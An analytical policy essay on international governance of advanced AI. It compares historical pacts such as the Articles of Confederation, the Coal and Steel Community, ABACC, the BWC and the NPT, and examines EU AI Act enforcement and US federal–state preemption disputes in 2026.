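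All these figures also assume that the members decide independently, which is least likely when one of them is a hegemon. Suppose three members depend on the hegemon for weapons or chips and always vote as it does. Under the four-of-seven rule, these four can pass anything and the other three can pass nothing without them, so the hegemon alone decides. The chance of misuse rises from 0.27% to 10%, which is the hegemon's own chance of being captured, and the chance that a sound action fails rises from 3.3% to 20%, which is its own chance of refusing.

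Raising the threshold to five would force the hegemon to find a partner outside its circle and reduce the risk of misuse to 2.7%. A sound action would still fail about 21% of the time, because the hegemon would keep its veto. Shared hardware can also break the assumption of independence. If every off-switch relied on the same chip design, one flaw might let an intruder use or disable them all.

### War, mistakes and hidden sites

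Both plans could lead to the war they are meant to prevent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better security may eventually make covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective. States could then threaten each other only with missiles, and every crisis would begin near the highest level of escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the race causes this danger and that MAIM merely brings some order to it. In their view, a state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor, and rivals would consider attacking it with or without an escalation ladder. This is persuasive if the forecast behind MAIM is right. But if governments would otherwise have hesitated, a doctrine that prepares them for sabotage and presents it as legitimate could make an attack more likely.

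The multi-sovereign strategy is riskier, because France, Britain or other European states might announce thresholds for intervention to push the superpowers into joining. Its author replies that states would use missiles only after trade restrictions, cyberattacks and other sabotage had failed, and that Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response. That example offers limited reassurance, because Russia had already invaded Ukraine and could absorb the damage, while a superpower might regard its main AI site as essential to its survival.

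Some RAND researchers propose making AI projects harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack, so that rivals gain less by attempting one. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Building resilience conflicts directly with MAIM, under which a state that fortifies its data centres appears to be preparing a bid for dominance. Resilience probably makes a crisis calmer when rivals are closely matched and neither expects a sudden victory, but it also protects a rival that is about to win.

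States might also halt a harmless project by mistake. Suppose inspectors watch 1,000 large data centres, one of which is secretly training a forbidden model, and their method catches 90% of violators but wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites. They should expect about eleven alarms, ten of them false. An alarm would therefore justify inspecting a site, but not bombing it. Hendrycks and Khoja defend the ladder on similar grounds, since its early steps give both sides a chance to talk before anyone does serious damage. But if a recursion took only weeks, states might feel they had to skip those steps.

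Better instruments would reduce false alarms, but governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. An essay in War on the Rocks describes the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, in which the two sides disagreed about the number of inspections. Each side's number reflected how much uncertainty its government would accept and did not come from seismologists. The treaty they eventually signed left out underground tests, which required intrusive inspection.

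Secret sites are the most serious technical problem. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that leading data centres are too large, and give off too much heat, to hide easily underground. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, but they cannot rule out that determined builders could do it, especially with only 10,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors ask to see the building plans of nuclear plants and check for hidden rooms. This would help at declared sites, but governments would have to depend heavily on spies, sales records and whistleblowers to find undeclared ones, and states have concealed much larger weapons programmes than this.

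The multi-sovereign strategy's answer to secret projects is that the common organisation would have vastly more computing power than any of them and would therefore stay well ahead. This holds only while the organisation keeps advancing. At the end of 2025 the largest data centres each held about 300,000 H100-equivalents, 30 times as many as a hidden site with 10,000. If the members voted for a pause and algorithms elsewhere kept improving threefold a year, in a little over three years the hidden site could match what the largest data centres could do when the pause began. A pause would therefore need a time limit, restrictions on research into better algorithms, or much more confidence that no such site existed.

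## Whether pacts without a dominant member hold

A voting threshold for off-switches protects people only if the members vote in time and accept the result. Hamilton and Wood doubted that equal states could do this, since no higher authority can make them comply. Deudney thinks they can restrain one another if they agree on the checks in advance. No state has yet tested a binding pact on advanced AI by breaking it, so the best evidence comes from older agreements about taxes, steel and weapons.

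### Thirteen states and a common treasury

Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress needed the votes of seven of the thirteen states for routine business, nine for matters such as war and treaties, and the consent of every state legislature to amend the Articles. A state could vote only if at least two of its delegates were present, so a state's absence had the same effect as a vote against.

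This put the peace treaty with Britain at risk. The two sides had six months to exchange ratifications, but for weeks in the winter of 1783–84 too few delegates turned up to represent the nine states needed to ratify it. Congress ratified the treaty in mid-January, too late for the document to cross the Atlantic by the deadline of 3 March, but Britain overlooked the delay.

Congress had more trouble raising money. It used requisitions, which set a total and divided it among the states. A 1786 requisition asked for $3,777,062, including about $646,000 from Virginia and about $57,000 from Delaware. The text, which Documenting the American South reproduces, calls the demand "obligatory on the States". Historians often put the proceeds at $663. Other requisitions raised more, and between 1782 and 1789 the states paid about 40% of the money Congress asked for. During the war they also supplied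 roughly half the soldiers it requested.

Dougherty and Cain (1997), in *Marginal Cost Sharing and the Articles of Confederation*, use a simple model of public goods to show why rational states would not share costs as the Articles intended. Suppose each dollar that Congress spent was worth $3 to the thirteen states together, divided equally. A state that paid a dollar would get back only 23 cents in benefits. It might still pay if the money also served a local purpose. If the dollar helped to keep a regiment on the state's own frontier, and the state valued that at another 80 cents, it would gain slightly by paying. The states were more willing to contribute when the army was nearby or when Congress owed money to their own citizens.

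Whether a state paid also depended on whether the others did. Dougherty (2009), in *The History of State Compliance*, quotes Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut, who complained that some states had paid nothing since the war and that others had stopped paying, "seeing that they were left to bear the whole burden". Edmund Randolph of Virginia thought every state used the probable failure of the others as a pretext for not paying. Everybody could see who had not paid, so better monitoring would not have helped.

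In February 1781 Congress sought an income of its own by asking for the power to collect import duties, which required every state's consent. Rhode Island, with less than 2% of the population, refused, and Virginia then withdrew its approval. The request failed in December 1782, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024). In April 1783 Congress proposed a duty that would last only 25 years, but New York, which earned a great deal from duties at its own port, blocked it.

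The Tax Foundation recounts that in 1786 Congress considered charging states 10% a year on late payments. This too would have needed an amendment, so the states that owed the most could have vetoed it. Congress never sent the proposal to the states.

The confederation did win the war, and its states settled most of their rival claims to western land. In 1782 a panel of judges gave Pennsylvania the Wyoming Valley, which Connecticut also claimed, and Connecticut's government accepted the ruling although nobody could have forced it to. Equal states could sometimes settle a dispute that a single decision would end, but they were much worse at sharing a cost that came back every year.

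### A common authority over coal and steel

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded the European Coal and Steel Community by a treaty of 1951. The mines and steelworks stayed with their owners, but the six countries pooled the power to regulate them. They also gave up tariffs, quotas and most subsidies on coal and steel traded among themselves.

A High Authority of nine people ran the Community and decided by majority vote. At most two could come from any one country, so the five votes needed for a decision had to come from at least three countries. The High Authority could tax coal and steel companies up to 1% of the value of their output without the governments' approval. It could also inspect the companies' records and impose fines, which national courts had to enforce.

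This arrangement met Hamilton's objection to the American confederation, because the High Authority did not have to ask governments for money or send an army to collect it. It also makes the Community an awkward example for supporters of a confederal pact, because for two industries it was closer to a small federation.

The governments kept a good deal of control through a council of ministers, which had to approve some of the most important decisions. On many matters a majority of the council had to include France or West Germany, the two largest producers. When cheap oil and American coal left European mines with huge unsold stocks in 1958, the High Authority wanted to declare a crisis and limit production. The council refused, and each government dealt with its own mines. In 1980, however, the governments agreed to declare a crisis in steel. The European Commission, which had taken over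 from the High Authority, then imposed production quotas on steelmakers for most of the decade and fined companies that exceeded them. The common body enforced rules on companies well but could do little when the larger governments opposed it.

The European Coal and Steel Community treaty ran for its full fifty years, until 2002. Each of the main members had a strong reason to stay. West Germany escaped the controls that the wartime Allies had placed on its heavy industry, and France gained secure access to German coal and a say over the steelworks that had armed Germany against it.

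The United States encouraged the Schuman Plan, lent the resulting European Coal and Steel Community $100 million in 1954 and kept troops in West Germany. Those troops made it easier for France to accept a German recovery. So although none of the Community's six members dominated it, a much stronger country outside it protected them all.

### How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

By the 1980s Argentina and Brazil had each built plants to enrich uranium outside international inspection, and each suspected that the other might make a bomb. After civilian governments replaced the generals in both countries, their presidents began to visit each other's nuclear sites. In 1991 the two countries promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up a joint agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), to check that both kept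 the promise.

The inspections work as follows:

1. Every nuclear plant records the material it receives, uses and ships. It reports these amounts to its national authority, which passes them to ABACC.
2. ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Most of them have ordinary jobs in their own country's nuclear institutions and inspect part-time.
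3. The inspectors weigh and sample the material, check seals and cameras, and compare the results with the records.
4. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the same plants under a separate agreement and reaches its own conclusions.
5. If one country seriously breaks the agreement, the other may suspend or end it and must inform the United Nations and the Organization of American States.

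Brazilian inspectors have good reason to be thorough, because an Argentine bomb would threaten their own country. They also have a reason to be fair, since Argentine colleagues will soon inspect plants in Brazil. Neither country can outvote the other on ABACC's governing commission, which has two members from each. The agreement contains no fines, and the only real penalty is that the other country may go back to its old programme.

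ABACC has never reported that Argentina or Brazil diverted material to a weapon, but it mainly inspects sites that their governments declare. In 2004, Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see its centrifuges in full, saying it was protecting its technology. Brazil and the IAEA then agreed on a way to check the material flowing in and out. AI companies would probably want a similar arrangement to protect their model weights.

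ABACC's contribution to the peace is harder to judge. Argentina and Brazil had not fought a war against each other since 1852, and their relations were improving before they created ABACC. It may have preserved trust that the two governments had built in other ways.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and now has almost 190 members. All have the same duty never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another may ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto, as the Soviet Union did.

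The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention at the start and secretly expanded its weapons programme at about the same time. Institutes that were supposed to make vaccines and medicines hid much of the work, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence analysts suspected the truth, but the United States had no right to inspect the plant.

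Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted that it existed in 1992. A member had broken the convention for its first seventeen years, and a laboratory accident and a defector did more to expose this than any of the treaty's procedures.

Diplomats negotiated a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 to 2001. The United States then rejected their draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. The first argument had some merit, because the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon and a dangerous laboratory can be small. Inspectors would have a similar problem with a data centre, where the same chips can run a hospital's software or train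 a forbidden model.

### North Korea's exit

If equal states cannot enforce their rules, one might expect a regime led by the strongest states to do better. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is such a regime. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, requires all other members to do without them, and relies on IAEA inspectors to check that they do. Those five are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

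North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. When inspectors arrived in 1992, their samples showed that it had probably separated plutonium more often than it had declared. They asked to see two sites that might hold waste from the undeclared separation, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal one day before the required three months' notice ran out, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactor in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors.

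That deal collapsed in 2002. The following January, North Korea left the treaty, claiming that only one day of its notice period remained. It tested a bomb in 2006. By then, governments had known for fourteen years that something was wrong, but they had no response they were willing to use, partly because North Korean artillery could hit Seoul and partly because China did not want its neighbour to collapse.

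The Non-Proliferation Treaty has still been useful despite North Korea's withdrawal. No other member has left since it took effect in 1970, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) calls the wider effort to stop their spread mostly successful, but notes that its own proposed agreement has a different aim. Non-proliferation keeps a weapon that some states have from reaching others, while a halt on superintelligence would stop everyone, including the superpowers, from building it. The twelve months' notice of withdrawal in MIRI's draft would give other members more time to respond than they had with North Korea.

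### AI bodies in late 2026

Existing AI agreements among formally equal states have much less power than any of these regimes. The most formal is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the European Union. Governments began signing the convention in September 2024. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

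The convention therefore had no legal force. As LexBlog explains, it needs five ratifications, at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not itself a member state. The EU signed for its own countries, so unless one of them also signs separately, the three must come from fifteen other European signatories, such as Norway, Ukraine and Britain. A waiting period of at least three months follows. If four more signatories had ratified the convention in mid-December 2026, it would have taken effect on 1 April 2027.

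Ratifying the convention would not create a body that can enforce it. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in Hungarian, explains that a conference of the parties would interpret the convention and monitor how members apply it but could not punish them. The article cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but has so far served mainly to let governments show their support for it. Before ratification, signatories still have a duty not to defeat the convention's purpose.

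Members can also decide much of what the convention requires of them. It applies to public authorities, but each member chooses how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, so although it could improve how a benefits office uses AI, it would do very little about a race between armed forces.

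Far more states support the United Nations' effort. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on how to govern it. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). China supported the panel and urged it to focus on helping countries build their own AI capacity.

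The experts serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. Their main job is to produce one report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", in the words of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). They cannot inspect a laboratory or demand information from a company. A preliminary report came out in July 2026, and a fuller one should follow in 2027.

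An annual report may be too slow to keep up with AI. The panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do has been doubling every few months, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*. If it doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reports.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compared the governments' statements and found little agreement on principles. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, but the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights in their joint statement. The governments also said little about where they could deal with risks to peace and security. The most promising common theme was wider access to AI technology.

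Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, observed that the United States and China both came to Geneva but were reluctant to make collective commitments. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues more generally that including everyone on equal terms gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it hard for participants to agree on anything substantial.

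The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains why the co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have a harder task than the first pair. They must hold negotiations on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, in time for a wider UN review in September 2027. Even if the negotiations produce a text, governments will be free to ignore it.

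The network of AI safety institutes is smaller and more technical. Ten members launched it in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Its members have tested the same models together, sometimes in several languages, to find out why their results differ.

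The network has no treaty, no binding votes and no right to enter a company's premises. But of these bodies, it is the most like ABACC in its daily work. British evaluators already test American companies' models before release, with the companies' permission. If the companies were required to allow these tests, and American evaluators could test British companies' models on the same terms, the two countries would have a simple form of mutual inspection. Including China would make the arrangement much more useful, though it would also be much harder to negotiate.

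### What the lasting pacts have in common

| Pact | Members | How others learn of a breach | What they can do about it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles of Confederation | 13 | Everyone can see who has not paid | Ask again | Lasted eight years |
| Coal and Steel Community | 6 at first | The common authority checks companies' records | Fine the companies through national courts | Ran its full fifty years |
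| ABACC | 2 | Each country inspects the other | Suspend or end the agreement | No reported diversion since 1991 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Almost 190 | Spies, defectors and accidents | Complain to the Security Council | Hidden Soviet programme until about 1992 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | About 190 | International inspectors | Complain to the Security Council | One member left and built a bomb |

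The two pacts that worked best had few members. One advantage of a small pact is that members can retaliate against a cheater without hurting others. If Brazil stops cooperating because Argentina has cheated, only Argentina suffers. If Virginia had stopped paying because Rhode Island refused, it would have hurt the other eleven states as well. But a pact can have many members and still work fairly well. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193, and by 2023 its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. They could not stop Syria, which joined in 2013, from using sarin again in 2017.

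Inspection is essential when a member can hide what it is doing, as the Soviet case shows, but it does not ensure that the other members act against a violation. The American states could see without inspectors which of them had not paid, and the IAEA caught North Korea early, yet in neither case did the others make the offender comply.

In both successful pacts, members also gained something at home that they would lose by leaving. The Community gave its members a larger market, and ABACC spared two governments in economic trouble the cost of an arms race. A pact that only forbids things has less to offer, but an AI pact could also give members shared models, safety research or access to chips, as Forethought's project and the multi-sovereign strategy would.

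Both pacts had outside support too. American troops protected the Community's members from one another and from the Soviet Union. The IAEA offers no military protection, but its second set of inspections makes it harder for Argentina and Brazil to overlook each other's breaches. The United States could guarantee an AI pact between Europe, Japan and South Korea, but this would leave them with the dependence they want to escape. No country is strong enough to guarantee a pact between the United States and China.

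MIRI compares a halt on superintelligence to a wartime coalition, in which a common danger holds rivals together. Athens and Sparta suspended their rivalry to fight Persia in 481 BC, and Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, welcomed the Soviet Union as an ally against Hitler. MIRI accepts that such coalitions last only as long as the threat. The Persian invasion ended in 479 BC, and Athens was soon collecting tribute from its allies. Ellsworth likewise said that the American states' worst neglect began when their war ended.

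A successful ban on superintelligence might weaken itself in the same way. The danger would remain as long as somebody could build the technology, but after twenty years without incident a new government might conclude that the threat had never been real. MIRI expects the threat to become clearer with time, which may be true while AI is advancing but is less likely once a halt has begun.

### How much five cases can prove

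These comparisons cannot show which feature makes a pact last. The four features (few members, inspection, a shared gain and outside support) allow sixteen possible combinations. The Community and ABACC each have all four in some form, so either might have survived with only two or three. Governments that already trust each other are also more likely to accept inspections, and that trust would make their pact last longer even if the inspections achieved little.

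The prize for cheating is probably a greater difference between AI and the successful cases. A steelmaker that exceeded its quota earned some extra money. A state that secretly built superintelligence might gain lasting power over everyone else. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats successfully and loses L if the others catch it in time. If p is the chance that they do, cheating pays on average when

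(1 − p)G > pL

The others therefore need at least a G / (G + L) chance of catching it. If G and L are both 10, a 50% chance is enough to deter it. If G rises to 1,000 and L stays at 10, they need a 99% chance. A heavier penalty would lower the required chance, but equal states find heavy penalties hard to agree on and dangerous to carry out. If leaders believe that superintelligence might escape their control, G is much smaller, or even negative, which makes deterrence easier.

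Governments could measure p before they relied on it. Two countries might each set up small data centres in secret, run harmless work on them, and invite the other's inspectors to find them. If the inspectors found 30 out of 30, one could be about 95% confident that they would miss fewer than one in ten. For the same confidence that they would miss fewer than one in a hundred, they would need about 300 successes in a row. A real cheat would try harder than the organisers of an exercise, so these results would be an upper limit on how often inspectors would find real violations. But even a few trials would be informative, especially if the inspectors failed.

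Trials cannot show whether governments would act on the inspectors' findings. The best evidence would be a case in which an AI pact ruled against one of its strongest members over something important, and the member obeyed. Compliance in a small dispute would be weaker evidence, just as Connecticut's acceptance of a boundary ruling did not mean that the states would pay their taxes.

Whether a pact holds also depends on how long a cheating member would need to turn a secret training run into an irreversible lead, which is partly a technical question. If it took two years, the other members could meet, argue and still respond in time, but if it took six weeks, they would have to agree on the response in advance and let somebody carry it out without another vote.

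## How the European Union and the United States divide authority over AI

The European Union and the United States provide more evidence about how divided authority over AI works than international bodies do, because few of those bodies can make binding rules. Both unions have binding AI laws and more than one level of government that could enforce them. By late 2026, one level in each union had failed to act.

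### What the AI Act gives to Brussels

Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union contains a proportionality rule as well as the subsidiarity rule. Even when the Union is better placed than its member states to act, it may do no more than the aim requires.

The AI Act of 2024 rests mainly on the Union's power to regulate the single market. If 27 countries each wrote their own rules for AI products, a company that met Portugal's rules might have to redesign its product for Austria, and neither country could remove that obstacle alone. The argument is sound, but it would justify common rules for almost any product. National parliaments' objections to the Act never reached the threshold for a formal review.

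The Act sets one body of rules and leaves much of the enforcement to national authorities, which generally cannot add to those rules. Member states may, however, protect workers more strongly, and military and national-security uses fall outside the Act. This arrangement fits Davies's complaint that the subsidiarity clause settles only who does the implementing.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office also supervises systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. Some examples show where the line falls:

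| System | Supervisor | When the main rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| The model behind ChatGPT | AI Office | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| ChatGPT itself, which OpenAI builds on its own model | AI Office | Transparency rules since 2 August 2026 |
| A Spanish company's tool for sorting job applications, built on OpenAI's model | National authority | 2 December 2027 |
| A device that reads hospital scans | National authority | 2 August 2028 |
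| A translation system in the European Parliament | European Data Protection Supervisor | Depends on the use |

Most of this division would pass the subsidiarity test. A general-purpose model is the same product in every member state, so 27 evaluations would largely repeat one another. Skilled evaluators are also scarce. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Divided equally, that would have been one or two people per member state. But national authorities know their own hospitals and employers, and can take complaints in the local language.

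Problems are likely where the two levels meet. If the Spanish tool rejects qualified applicants, the Spanish authority has to find out whether the tool or OpenAI's model is at fault. It can examine the tool itself but needs the AI Office's help with the model, so a delay at either level would hold up the case.

### The Commission's new powers

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect. It can now demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale in Europe and fine its provider, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

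Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address, including biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI. A subsidiarity test would move decisions about similar risks above the state.

On 29 August the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information. One group concerned safety, security and independent testing, and Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that some of the world's leading developers received them. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. These rules bind companies directly, without depending on governments to pass on an order, which is the kind of law Hamilton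 wanted. But a request for information is only a preliminary step, and it is uncertain whether the Commission would keep a popular American model off the market.

The Commission also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Still, by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

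### Delayed rules and missing authorities

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The rules for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. It centralised some enforcement by giving the AI Office its role in supervising AI on the largest platforms.

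Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. Fifteen months later, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had still named none, according to Oikonomikos Tachydromos' *Europe: Unable to coordinate on AI* (2026, in Greek), citing Politico. Ten other governments had made provisional decisions that needed formal approval. The remaining 11 of the 27 had an authority fully in place.

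By August, companies had to make clear when people were talking to a chatbot, but Denmark had no national supervisor to receive the public's complaints, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported. The Commission runs its own complaint tool, but the AI Office cannot simply take over cases that belong with a national authority when that authority is missing.

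Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against the governments that had missed the deadline. The Commission regularly starts such proceedings. In September it sent letters of formal notice to most member states for missing deadlines on laws covering energy, pollution and human trafficking, and gave them two months to reply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026).

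The Commission can put pressure on OpenAI much faster than on a member state such as Croatia, because it would have to win two cases at the EU's Court of Justice before the court could penalise a government for breaching the AI Act. After winning the first, it would have to see whether the government complied before bringing the second. The court can impose a penalty in its first judgment if a government misses the deadline for turning a directive into national law, but the AI Act is a regulation, which applies without a national law to carry it out.

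The lack of these authorities has done less damage than it might have, because the Omnibus postponed much of their work. But the Commission had cited delays in setting them up, along with missing technical standards, as reasons for the postponement. Countries that had prepared on time therefore had to wait too, as did the people the rules were supposed to protect.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) criticises the Omnibus from the other direction. She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only delay the problem. This criticism and the complaint about slow governments could both be right. If the duties are too heavy and the authorities too weak, both problems could return in December 2027.

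### How American states came to legislate first

In the United States, the central government has failed to pass a comprehensive law on AI. States can make laws on health, safety or consumer protection without Congress's permission, although a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call pre-emption. Daniel Didech, a state representative in Illinois, said that states had "no choice but to try to fill in the gaps", according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal*.

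California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on 1 January 2026, along with several narrower laws listed in National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). The Act requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who reveal dangers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It still requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. Its SB 315 also requires audits, which California's law does not. All three laws are aimed mainly at companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

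Many more state laws deal with particular uses of AI, such as companion chatbots or employment decisions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

### Attempts to override the states

Congress has repeatedly considered overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reports that Republican lawmakers were promoting similar language again by November, but they did not get it into law.

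President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving certain federal broadband funds. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports on Alan Butler, a lawyer who has argued at every stage that the president cannot repeal a state's law. An executive order directs only federal officials, but it can still make a state law more expensive to keep, which is what Pettit means by replacing an option with the same option plus a penalty.

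In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI, to protect people from discrimination by automated systems. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case, its first intervention against a state AI law. Within three weeks a judge suspended enforcement at both sides' request. On 14 May Colorado replaced the law with a much narrower one, according to National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

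Federal pressure was probably only part of the reason Colorado repealed its original AI law. Governor Jared Polis had doubts when he signed it, and the legislature had already postponed it before xAI sued. But no court ruled on whether Colorado could have such a law, so the main legal question remained open. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. By then Colorado had repealed its law (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

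Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have tried to find a compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their first draft, from June, which would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze.

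Their FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, is narrower. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still protect children and regulate how people and businesses use AI.

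On 19 November Trahan proposed turning this ceiling, which would stop states from going beyond the federal rules in those three areas, into a floor. Federal law would then override only weaker state laws. If Congress set a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, New York's 72-hour deadline would clearly be stricter. It is less obvious what a court should do if one law made developers publish their safety tests in full and the other kept some results secret so that attackers could not use them, since either could be defended as protecting the public better.

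No federal law had settled the matter by early December 2026. Obernolte said on 22 November that a bill could still pass that year, according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026). But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that he had not agreed to Trahan's changes and that she might go ahead without him.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto a bill that passed. Overriding his veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. The states are likely to keep making most of the rules on AI, at least for a while.

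Many state officials want a federal AI law as long as it leaves state laws in place. Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reports that 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for mandatory safety testing and a ban on pre-emption. In the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026), governors of both parties called for clearer federal and state roles. They want the federal government to handle national and international risks and states to govern how AI is used in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. The subsidiarity test would divide authority in much the same way. It would also mean that California, New York and Illinois are regulating something that is properly a federal responsibility, and that they are doing so because the federal government has not.

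### Experiments without results

At a debate in December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy" that can try different rules and give Congress examples to build on (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

States copy one another. Fiefia's bill had the same 15-day reporting deadline and $500 million revenue threshold as California's law, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same limit of 10^26 operations as both. The first draft of Texas's AI law resembled Colorado's, but the final version was much narrower.

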